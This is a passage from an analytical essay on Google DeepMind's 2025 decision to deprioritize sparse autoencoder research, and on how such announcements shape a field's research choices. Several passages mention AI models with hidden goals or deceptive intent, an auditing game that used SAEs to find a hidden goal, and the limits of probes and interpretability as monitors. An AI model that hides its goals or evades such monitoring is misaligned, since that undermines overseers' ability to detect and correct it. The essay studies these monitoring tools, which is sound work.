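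Kitcher's argument depends on separating believing an idea from working on it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. The geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off for it, even if du Toit's choice looked irrational given the evidence at the time. In Kitcher's view, working on an idea that looks inferior makes sense only for someone who belongs to a community and cares about what it finds out. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* draws nearly the same distinction. It says that continuing with a more ambitious vision of SAEs is reasonable for someone with a promising direction, but that people should distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are great.

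Self-interest can preserve some of this variety. Kitcher supposed that each chemist wants a prize, and that if a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of winning. A crowded method is then less attractive because each person's chance is smaller. With the numbers above, 85 chemists would end up on crystallography and 15 on guesswork, and the chance of success would be 70 percent, not far below the best possible. Self-interest fails to preserve variety if a neglected method needs a critical mass, because one person who switches to it achieves nothing. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A team like DeepMind's can use the same power to withdraw a noticeable share of a small field's effort from a direction in one decision.

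Hedging also takes time. Kitcher found that when rival theories have nearly equal merit, a field should back the leading one alone if immediate progress is valuable enough, or if even a true theory is unlikely to overcome its current problems. MIRI made a similar argument for dropping a slow project in 2020.

### Counting the same evidence twice

All of this assumes that people know how much less promising a direction has become. They have to estimate that from the evidence, and an announcement makes it easy to count some of the evidence twice.

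Suppose a researcher gives a method a 30 percent chance of being transformative, meaning that it would change what the whole field can do. Then a study finds that the method loses to a simple baseline. Suppose this result is a third as likely if the method is transformative as if it isn't. Applying Bayes's rule means multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 1/3, which lowers them from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.14, a probability of 12.5 percent.

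Four such results multiply the odds by 1/81 and leave a probability of about 0.5 percent. But multiplying all four ratios is valid only if the results are independent, meaning that one failure helps predict the next only through what it reveals about the method. If the four studies overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds fall by a factor of 9 and the probability is about 4.5 percent.

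| How the researcher counts the evidence | Chance that the method is transformative |
|---|---|
| No results yet | 30% |
| Four results with the weight of two | 4.5% |
| Four independent results | 0.5% |
| Four independent results, plus the announcement as a fifth | 0.2% |

Someone who believes 4.5 percent might well keep a small team on the method as a long shot. At 0.2 percent, hardly anyone would.

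The last row of the table is a mistake, because a team that announces a decision based on four studies has not run a fifth. Readers who already know the four studies behind Smith and colleagues' decision should give the announcement little further weight. It is still some evidence, because a team that has worked with a method for years has seen failures it never wrote up. But the team disagreed about how much its probing experiment should count, which is a reason not to treat the decision as a precise measurement.

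The four studies were not independent, since Nanda, Rajamanoharan and Conmy each worked on two of them and all four relied mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs. The shared researchers matter because the same people tend to choose similar tasks and make similar mistakes, but the shared SAEs probably matter more.

Another invented example shows how much this can limit the evidence. Suppose a good SAE fails a given test 30 percent of the time if SAEs are transformative and 90 percent of the time if they aren't, which again gives a ratio of 1/3. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that this particular set of SAEs came out badly, in which case it fails 90 percent of the time whether or not SAEs are transformative. After four failures, the chance that SAEs are transformative is about 8 percent. A hundred more failures with the same SAEs would barely lower it, because they could all be due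 to a bad set. A single failure with SAEs from a different source would lower it more, so the few tests that used other SAEs, such as the repetition on Llama 3.1 8B, are valuable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later added a different kind of test, on synthetic data whose true features are known, and three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features.

The same arithmetic applies to successes. A result three times as likely under the hopeful hypothesis would cancel one of the failures. The published record can mislead in both directions. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on downstream tasks. Either few people had run such tests or the failures had gone unpublished. If the failures had gone unpublished, readers were too optimistic about SAEs before any announcement.

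### Following whoever leaves first

Many people will never look at the evidence and will notice only who has left. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled people who decide in turn, each with some private information and knowledge of earlier choices. At some point it becomes rational for people to ignore their own information and copy the others. They called this an informational cascade. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behavior the same year.

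Suppose labs decide one after another whether to continue with a method, and continuing is the right choice. Each lab has run a private experiment that gives the right answer two times in three. Each lab sees earlier labs' decisions but not their results, and follows its own experiment if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first lab does what its experiment indicates. If the second lab makes the same choice, the third lab knows of two experiments on that side. It copies them even if its own experiment disagrees, because two outweigh one. The fourth lab therefore learns nothing from the third lab's choice and copies too, as does every lab after it. The first two labs are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and both right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, their results cancel out and the next two labs start afresh. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right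 one, and the field makes the wrong choice one time in five. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a person with balanced evidence flips a coin, which raises the chance of the wrong choice to two in seven.

The labs collectively have much better information than this. If 25 labs pooled their experiments and followed the majority result, they would be wrong only about 4 percent of the time.

The problem is worse when the field has a respected leader. If everyone knows that the first lab's experiments are right 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than anyone else's, then a second lab whose experiment disagrees should defer to the first, and so should every lab after it. The whole field then copies one lab and is wrong 30 percent of the time. DeepMind's team had trained the SAEs that many others used, so it was an obvious candidate for the lab that others would copy.

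When teams publish their evidence along with their decisions, the cascade weakens because everyone can use the results of every experiment, including those from labs that went along with the majority. Enough contrary results will eventually change people's minds, whereas a cascade based on choices alone never corrects itself. MIRI's 2020 announcement gave other researchers only a decision to copy or ignore. Smith and colleagues described their datasets, jailbreaks and scores, and within days readers were arguing over whether the test had been fair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues put their code online, so anyone can rerun their comparison with a different SAE.

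Cascades also break easily, since they rest on the information of the few people who chose first. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, a thousand people choose in turn, each with a private signal that is right 75 percent of the time, and they settle on the right choice 81 percent of the time. If an average of one extra signal becomes public during the sequence, this rises to 86 percent, and with ten, to 98 percent. A modest study with open data can therefore have a large effect on a field that has been following its leaders.

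Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that releasing noisy public information before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the first to choose rely on it and reveal less of what they know themselves. Their example is oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowers cholesterol. A new study contradicted the reports and ended the fad, and a later one found that oat bran is moderately effective. Once a cascade has begun, though, and people are copying earlier choices whatever their own information, any new public information helps those who have yet to choose. The DeepMind post is probably an example of this. Much of the field had already converged on SAEs when few people had compared them with simpler methods, so the rush into SAEs may have been a cascade.

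Unlike the researchers in the model, real researchers talk to each other and can change direction more than once. The calculation fairly describes only people who know that a group has left but not why, such as a student choosing a topic based on hearsay.

### Whether less communication would help

In the cascade model, each lab gets evidence about a method whether or not it works on it. In practice, a lab that drops a method stops producing evidence about it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a model with this feature, and his results seem to count against publishing announcements at all.

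The researchers in his model are like doctors choosing between two drugs. Every doctor knows that the old drug works 50 percent of the time. The new one works 50.1 percent of the time, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random belief about the new drug, gives a batch of patients whichever drug looks better, and updates by Bayes's rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Results from the old drug provide no evidence about the new one, so if a run of bad luck persuades every doctor to drop the new drug, they will never find out that it was better.

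In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that better-connected communities learned faster but were more often wrong. When doctors testing a new drug all see each other's results, misleadingly bad results reach everyone at once. When the doctors are arranged in a ring and see only their two neighbors' results, a few can remain unaware of the bad results, continue with the new drug and eventually persuade the rest. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) showed that extreme starting beliefs preserve diversity just as limited communication does. With both at once, however, the disagreement never ends and the community never settles on the better option.

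If DeepMind's team had said nothing, more people would have gone on testing SAEs. But Zollman's result gives only limited support for pivoting quietly, because it holds only under narrow conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran his simulations with other settings, at least 10,000 times each, varying the success rate of the better option from 50.1 to 70 percent and the size of the community from 4 to 100 people. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, each collected little data at a time and the two options were almost equally good. Otherwise it made learning slower and no more reliable. The paper treats the model as showing something that could happen, which deserves further investigation but doesn't justify advice to real communities.

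Alignment meets some of these conditions. Few groups work on any one method, and many of their results come from a handful of experiments. But in the probing studies, the difference between SAEs and linear probes was easy to detect, so withholding the results on that task would only have delayed other researchers in learning about it. It is less clear whether improved SAEs will someday be valuable, and a premature consensus on that question could do lasting damage. Even there, researchers can disagree without hiding results from each other. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists individual inertia among the mechanisms that slow convergence. Researchers like Garriga-Alonso, who still believed in SAEs after reading the negative results, provide that inertia without depriving anyone else of information.

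The historical case that Zollman used is also doubtful. Doctors long believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was the main cause. According to the usual story, researchers took the bacterial theory seriously until 1954, when the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, which led researchers to abandon the idea for decades. His method could not have detected the bacterium. The case seems to be a clear example of one prominent group's negative result stopping a good line of research.

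Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked how much research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers was left for Palmer's study to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those did so in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a word built on it. Most of the field had moved away from the bacterial explanation long before Palmer published, because earlier bacterial studies had failed to replicate, surgery to reduce acid seemed to work, and many doctors blamed stress. The search did not cover papers in other languages, unpublished work or grant applications, but it is still much better evidence than the story that Palmer's study ended the research, which nobody had checked.

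Radomski and colleagues could find no other historical case in which a widely publicized misleading result clearly led a whole field to abandon a good theory. Usually a disputed result starts a controversy, and the more people read it, the more likely someone is to notice its faults. Researchers had published a warning about Palmer's staining method before he used it, and he cited their paper. The ulcer case is also a warning about assigning causes in hindsight. Historians may one day say that the decline of SAEs began in March 2025, although some researchers had already left for other reasons.

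### How slowly other sciences let go

The cascade and network models both describe a field that gives up too soon. Data on what scientists do after someone contradicts a well-known claim mostly suggest the opposite problem, that scientists hold on to the claim for too long.

In medicine, two famous 1993 studies linked vitamin E to a lower risk of heart disease. Both observed people who chose for themselves whether to take the vitamin. In 2000, a large randomized trial comparing vitamin E with a placebo found no benefit. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) sampled papers from 1997, 2001 and 2005 that cited the 1993 studies and judged whether each was favorable to the claim. Half of the papers sampled from 2005 were still favorable.

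They found similar persistence for two other claims in papers from 2006. Of the papers citing a well-known article on beta-carotene as a protection against cancer, 62.5 percent favored the claim, about a decade after randomized trials had contradicted it. For estrogen as a protection against Alzheimer's disease, the figure was 61.7 percent, two years after the contradicting trials. Papers that also cited the contradicting trials were much less favorable, so the claims persisted partly because many writers never mentioned the contrary evidence. Some writers who did mention it had reasonable defenses of the claims, such as differences in the patients or doses.

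Psychology gives cleaner cases, because researchers there have repeated well-known experiments under conditions close to the originals. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) examined four prominent findings that large multi-laboratory replications had strongly contradicted. Favorable citations of the original studies fell only slightly afterwards, and unfavorable ones rose slightly. Most papers that cited an original study did not cite the replication. Among those that cited both and still favored the original, only about half explicitly defended it.

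Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones*, covered more studies in less depth, using three projects that tried to repeat 100 experiments from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not close after the failure became public. Only 12 percent of later citations of the failed studies acknowledged the failure.

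Citations are an imperfect measure of influence because people cite papers out of habit or as background, and a favorable citation doesn't show that anyone built on the claim. These studies also concern factual claims, whereas an announcement concerns a research direction that could improve. The people behind the original findings usually didn't lead the move away from them, but DeepMind's team did lead the move away from a tool it had helped to build. A deprioritization announcement from people who worked on the direction is probably harder to ignore than an outsider's replication, but nobody has measured the difference.

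Under-reaction is therefore as real a risk as over-reaction, and the two probably affect different people. In the vitamin E study, papers in specialist journals were more favorable to the old claim than papers in general medical journals, which suggests that the people closest to a claim are the slowest to give it up. A researcher who has spent a year on SAEs has a similar reason to find fault with a negative result, while someone choosing a first project has no such investment and may abandon the direction after reading a headline. Specialists can guard against their own bias by citing the contrary evidence and answering it, which most of the citing papers in psychology failed to do. For a new SAE method, that means reporting how a well-tuned linear probe does on the same task.

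## What happened to sparse autoencoder research afterwards

Researchers kept working on SAEs after March 2025, and some published more favorable results than those that had discouraged the DeepMind team. It is much harder to say whether the announcement led researchers to do less of this work.

### What could show that effort moved

A count of SAE papers before and after the post would depend heavily on the search term. The name "sparse autoencoder" is older than today's language models (Jørgensen and Hansen trace it to lecture notes from 2011), so a search for it also finds work unrelated to interpreting them. It misses papers that mention only transcoders, which Smith and colleagues' forecast also covered. Conference papers also appear some time after researchers decide what to work on. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs for *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026),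 which was online by October 2025 but appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, only the following year.

Even a perfect count could not isolate the effect of the announcement, because everyone in the field could read it, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Suppose researchers published 50 SAE papers a quarter before the post and 70 after it. The post could still have greatly reduced output if they would otherwise have published 120. Other bad news for SAEs arrived at about the same time. AxBench came out in January 2025 and the study of 113 probing datasets in February, so a student who dropped SAEs in April may have been reacting to either. The closest thing to an unaffected group is scientists who train SAEs on protein or genome models, few of whom presumably read alignment forums. But their aims differ from those of alignment researchers, so a difference between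 the two groups would be hard to interpret.

Staffing estimates have similar problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people apply light tools, such as probes and steering, to concrete safety problems, which is roughly the kind of work the DeepMind team moved towards. However, a figure for one year cannot show whether people moved into this work, and the category is loose. The people listed include Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers. The category also includes the auditing game in which two teams used SAEs to find a hidden goal, so the same person could count as both a pragmatic researcher and an SAE user.

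Researchers' own stated reasons are more informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites the DeepMind results among its reasons for testing whether SAEs find meaningful features at all. In that case the post led to more SAE research, though the research was critical. Garriga-Alonso, who had defended SAEs after enthusiasm for them collapsed, co-wrote at least three papers between May 2025 and February 2026 on how SAEs go wrong and how to test them. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) from the DeepMind team described their next release of SAEs as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". They are well placed to notice such a surge, but they gave no figures, and people who release a tool have some incentive to believe that others want it.

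### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, 2025, nine months after the deprioritization announcement. It provides SAEs and related tools for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most of the earlier studies had used the previous generation, Gemma 2. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The team believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

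Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The tools differ in which of these parts they approximate.

| Tool | What it approximates | Where the team trained it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation at one point in the model | Three points in every layer, all five sizes |
| Transcoder | The computation of one MLP | Every layer, all five sizes |
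| Crosscoder | The activations at several layers together | Four layers, all five sizes |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The MLP computations of all layers together | The two smallest sizes only |

The team applied some of the lessons from March in the training. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, it had the models answer users' prompts from open datasets and briefly continued training its ordinary SAEs on the replies, a kind of fine-tuning that had helped in the harmful-intent experiment. The team also penalized latents that are active too often, and an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10 percent of tokens. To reduce feature absorption, the team used the Matryoshka method.

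The release fits the March wording fairly well, though it looks like a reversal. Smith and colleagues had deprioritized fundamental SAE research but said they would keep SAEs in their toolkit. Training known designs on a new family of models is closer to building a tool than to fundamental research. In December the team's view had hardly changed. McDougall and colleagues were interested in analyzing large circuits and in using SAEs for practical tasks such as debugging strange behavior, but were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". Conmy, Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both documents.

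Even with this release, most of the team could have been working on other things. According to the paper, McDougall did most of the project, so it took an enormous amount of computing but may not have needed many people. In October 2025, Nanda co-wrote a paper on the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, an example of model diffing, which was one of the three directions the team had named in March. In December the team also published a broader interpretability strategy built around concrete tasks.

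The release doesn't entirely fit the announcement that the team was deprioritizing SAE research. To make the multi-layer tools affordable, the team started them from the trained single-layer ones and developed a new procedure that skips latents duplicating one already chosen from an earlier layer. Most people would call that research on improving SAEs. The release also made SAE research cheaper for everyone else, which is odd for a team that thought the field had over-invested in it. It makes more sense if the team objected mainly to the kind of work people were doing. The open problems listed by McDougall and colleagues include finding out what SAEs miss and finding tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

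McDougall and colleagues point out that a full suite of good SAEs is expensive to train compared with probes or steering vectors. DeepMind probably did more for SAE research by supplying such a suite and leaving much of the research to others than it could have done by keeping two or three of its own people on new designs.

The blog announcement is much more enthusiastic than the technical paper. It compares the tools to a microscope that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about", and it does not mention the March decision or any comparison with simpler methods. McDougall and colleagues wrote in the paper that people have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality and that SAEs miss some features completely. Someone who read only the blog could easily conclude that DeepMind had changed its mind about SAEs.

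### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Anthropic was pursuing the SAE-related methods that DeepMind's forecast had also covered. In the same month as the DeepMind post, Anthropic's interpretability team published work that used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model reaches an answer.

An ordinary transcoder takes the input *x* of one MLP and approximates the MLP's output:

ŷ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + Wx

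The sum has the same form as an SAE's except for the last term, a linear map that DeepMind included in many of its transcoders. With this term, the latents don't have to represent the linear part of the computation.

If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is also linear, so they can calculate it by multiplying. Suppose a latent has strength 2 and each unit of strength adds 0.4 to the input of a later latent. The earlier latent then contributes 0.8, which is 80 percent of the later latent's input if that input totals 1.0. To draw an attribution graph, researchers run a prompt through the model, calculate these contributions for all the active latents and the predicted token, and remove the latents that contribute little. The resulting graph shows intermediate steps between the prompt and the answer.

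A model often spreads one concept over several layers, so separate transcoders represent it repeatedly. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can write to the MLP outputs of several layers, so the diagram needs fewer latents. McDougall and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 1B with the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", which the model presumably completes with the rest of the acronym. The cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents than the ordinary transcoders to account for the same share of the total influence, as Anthropic had found on its own models.

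A smaller diagram is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, and Anthropic's method did not work reliably on most prompts. The method also needs a lot of compute because its number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, which is probably why DeepMind stopped at the two smallest models. Still, by December 2025 DeepMind was training and releasing the tools that Anthropic had introduced, so the two companies were closer than they appeared in Hendrycks and Hiscott's newsletter.

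### A reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen returned to the AxBench steering test, in which SAEs had done far worse than prompting. They suspected that the automatic descriptions of latents were the problem, so they labeled latents with human data instead.

They used posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and treated the latent as detecting a topic if the share passed a threshold. They then scored how well each latent matched each tag:

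score = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that both the latent and the tag mark as containing the topic, FP is the number that only the latent marks, and FN is the number that only the tag marks. The weight *w* depends on how common the tag is. At their settings it is about 10 for a tag on 1 percent of posts, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. For example, a latent that catches 40 of 50 baseball posts and wrongly flags two others scores 80 / (80 + 20 + 10), or about 0.73. The heavy penalty favors high thresholds, at which a latent counts as detecting a topic only when the topic dominates the post. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags, as well as latents that a separate test predicted would steer poorly, and kept the 50 best pairs.

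To steer Gemma 2 9B, Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the chosen latent at a high strength while the model answered 20 ordinary instructions, and a language model graded the answers as in AxBench. On several forums the SAE scored about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. It still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their settings on only one layer and seven of the forums, so the other layer and the remaining four forums are a fair check that they hadn't fitted the settings to the test.

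The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, possibly because simple tags are easier for a model to understand, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. Their better evidence is that SAE steering came close to prompting on the same tags in how well the answers included the concept. The remaining gap must then lie mostly in how well the model followed the instruction and how fluently it wrote. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

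The task had also changed. AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well a method can steer a model towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with an SAE, looked for concepts it could steer towards, and kept the best matches. Their result shows that these SAEs contain latents whose effects match their labels, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a latent for it.

Other researchers also got better steering from SAEs by choosing and using latents differently. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) steered with the single most relevant latent. Steering at a constant strength tended to make the model repeat one word, so Xie reduced the strength token by token. This method beat the difference in means on mathematical reasoning and matched it on instruction following. But steering with the latent had much the same effect as adding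 a guiding token to the text, so a simpler method may work as well.

Wang and colleagues chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token predictions. This raised their steering scores by 52.5 percent over the best earlier selection rule. Across their 90 SAEs, steering scores had a rank correlation of 0.298 with the usual automatic interpretability scores. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation disappeared once they selected the latents that steer best. Improving an SAE's interpretability score therefore does not necessarily make it more useful for steering.

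### Narrower data and a repaired defect

Another line of work trained SAEs on less varied text. A fixed-size dictionary that has to cover the whole internet will use most of its latents on common patterns. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 percent of them.

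O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size on the same layer of two Gemma 2 models. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance at every level of sparsity. Human and automated raters found that the medical SAEs had latents for specific clinical ideas such as infectious mononucleosis, while broad SAEs tended to have latents for frequent but uninformative tokens. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that a reasonably small SAE can learn all the features a single domain requires.

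SAEs trained on medical text unsurprisingly reconstruct it better than general ones. The result is consistent with the DeepMind team's experience that fine-tuning on chat data helped, and with Anthropic's bioweapons classifier, which did well after extra training on biology. But O'Neill and colleagues measured reconstruction, interpretability and the structure of the remaining error. They did not compare SAEs with a simpler method on a downstream task, which is the kind of test that had counted against SAEs in March. A domain-specific SAE also loses part of the method's original appeal, since someone has to decide beforehand where to look.

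When researchers train SAEs, especially on models of images or biological sequences, between 50 and 95 percent of the latents may never become active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, traces this defect to a few numbers in the activations that are large for every input and make most latents permanently inactive before training begins. Subtracting the average activation first fixed the problem in every model the researchers tested, including models of language, images, proteins and genomes. This is very close to what Smith and colleagues had recommended to people who continued working on SAEs. It should reduce the compute SAEs need and make them more reliable, although an active latent is not necessarily meaningful.

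### Nearly random baselines

The most serious new criticism came in February 2026 from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which examined whether the usual tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. Its first experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were present at a time, to train SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and the right sparsity.

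When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. BatchTopK, for example, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents per input, recovered 99.9 percent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, so the reconstruction scores did not reveal that most features were missing. This is worrying for safety research because features for deception or dangerous knowledge may well be rare.

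Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the researchers limited what parts of the SAEs could learn and checked whether the scores fell. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. The researchers trained some SAEs with a frozen random encoder and others with a frozen random decoder. In a milder version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

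The mild version nearly matched the fully trained SAEs. For one design, it explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for the trained SAE. For another, its latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. It also did as well as the trained SAEs or better in a test of editing single facts without disturbing others. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse in some tests. They explained about 60 percent of the variance and scored roughly 0.6 on the fact-editing test, where a trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. But a frozen decoder tied with the trained SAE at 0.70 in detecting a concept with one latent.

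It is therefore an exaggeration to say that random SAEs match trained ones. The closest competitor could still learn a lot, because its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. Two random directions in this model's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that moves as far as this rule allows can reach a cosine of 0.6 with one it was unrelated to at the start. The frozen versions were only half random, since training could still adjust the other half. The results do show that an SAE can score well on these measures for reasons other than finding the model's own features.

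The size of the dictionary partly explains this. The SAEs in the main experiment had 73,728 latents. If each latent ranked eight positive and eight negative examples at random, about six would still put all eight positives on top. The researchers presented their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They proposed requiring new designs to beat the frozen baselines by a wide margin.

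### Looking for what nobody labeled

The tests SAEs lost before March 2025 all concerned concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. When researchers don't know which concept matters, they have no labels and cannot train a probe, but an SAE can still give them a list of candidates. Before March 2025, SAEs had worked best for this purpose, with latents exposing stray question marks and wrong grammar labels. Many defenders of SAEs have since fallen back on this use.

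In its December announcement, DeepMind credited the first Gemma Scope with enabling safety research on hallucination, secrets that a model knows, and ways to train safer models. The papers it linked for the last two came out in October and July 2025, respectively, after the deprioritization. McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems also includes several searches of this kind, such as those for misleading coincidences in a model's reasoning, hidden goals, and changes caused by fine-tuning.

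The frozen baselines cast some doubt on this use too, because even SAEs with partly random components produced latents that seemed to represent clear ideas, such as words about kindness. A readable latent is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses the concept. This matters a great deal when a latent seems to show that a model intends to deceive, but not when a latent draws attention to a fault in a dataset, because a person can confirm the fault by looking at the data.

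Steering is one way to check a latent's label. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that if amplifying a latent makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is more than an accident of the dataset used to choose it. The check isn't conclusive, because amplifying a latent can produce an effect that the latent never has in normal use. Discovery also has baselines, such as semantic search or having a language model read the training data, and semantic search had already done well in the auditing game. The case for discovery is better than the case for detection, but researchers have tested it much less strictly.

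### The March forecasts against the record

Smith and colleagues expected that SAEs and their relatives would not be a game changer any time soon. That forecast had held up by the summer of 2026. The most favorable steering result was still worse than prompting, and the best tool for tracing circuits was too expensive for DeepMind to train beyond its two smallest models. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because the team never said what would count as a game changer. About 15 months of evidence is also too little to judge their further suggestion that SAEs may never be one.

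The expectation that SAEs would keep some niche uses has held up better than the team's tone in March suggested. Researchers have used SAEs to study information that models withhold, elicit step-by-step reasoning and examine protein models. It is unclear how many of these uses will remain worthwhile when compared with simpler methods. Xie's reasoning latent, for example, may offer little beyond what a guiding token provides.

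The claim that the field had over-invested in SAEs is the hardest to judge, because it concerns how much the work was worth relative to the alternatives, and counting papers or people doesn't measure that. The later evidence supports a narrower claim, that the effort researchers put into raising reconstruction and interpretability scores was probably worth less than people believed at the time. The frozen baselines showed that an SAE can score well on both without having learned much about the model, and Wang and colleagues found that interpretability scores are poor predictors of which SAEs steer well. This evidence doesn't show that the field put too much effort into SAEs overall, since finding these problems also took SAE research.

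The team had said that it might return to the work after significant progress on the core problems of SAEs. By 2026 researchers had made real progress on dead latents, overactive latents and absorption, but much less on missing concepts. In December 2025 DeepMind evidently did not think the condition had been met. The chat versions of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs are public, so outsiders could judge for themselves by repeating the harmful-intent experiment. If a probe on the new SAEs' approximations does almost as well on unfamiliar prompts as a probe on the raw activations, the new SAEs have kept the information the old ones discarded.

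## Later announcements, from September 2025 to 2026

After March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained its direction twice more. Both explanations addressed how much of a neural network anyone can hope to understand, a much broader subject than SAEs.

### Nanda's change of mind

80,000 Hours interviewed Neel Nanda, who leads the team, in July 2025 and released the interview in September. He described his time in the field as a journey from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism".

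The ambition came from some striking early results. Chris Olah's research on image models had found neurons that detected curves, and one that responded to all kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nanda studied a model that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). He worked out from its weights that it used an algorithm based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. These results suggested that researchers might eventually understand everything important in a large model. Nanda thought they might well fall short, but that the possible benefit justified trying.

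By 2025 he had concluded that this vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He no longer expected anyone to understand enough of a model to rule out hidden deception. He didn't expect any other method to provide such a guarantee either, and compared it to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. He thought more modest uses of a model's internals had gone well. In one project, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and others found chess problems that DeepMind's AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't, and taught the grandmasters the strategic idea behind AlphaZero's moves.

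Nanda said he now sees a high chance that interpretability is a "medium big deal", whereas he once saw a low chance that it would be an incredibly big one. He could still value the field as much as before, or more. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 2 percent chance of 100 units of value has an expected value of 2, while a 50 percent chance of 10 units has an expected value of 5. He asked listeners not to conclude that people should massively scale down investment in the field or give up on it.

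In the episode summary, the host, Robert Wiblin, wrote that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". That is a fair guess at Nanda's view but stronger than what Nanda said when he explained his change of mind. Wiblin balanced this later in the summary by calling interpretability one of the best tools available.

The interview itself contained a more serious misunderstanding. Wiblin asked about the finding that probes could detect "harmful intentions in an AI" 99.9 percent of the time. Nanda replied that people would probably be more impressed by this than they should be. The probe detected that a user's prompt was harmful, which doesn't mean the model intended any harm, and nobody had yet had much chance to attack such probes. The figure in the March post was also an AUROC, not the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches. The transcript's heading for this passage still refers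 to "harmful intentions in AIs".

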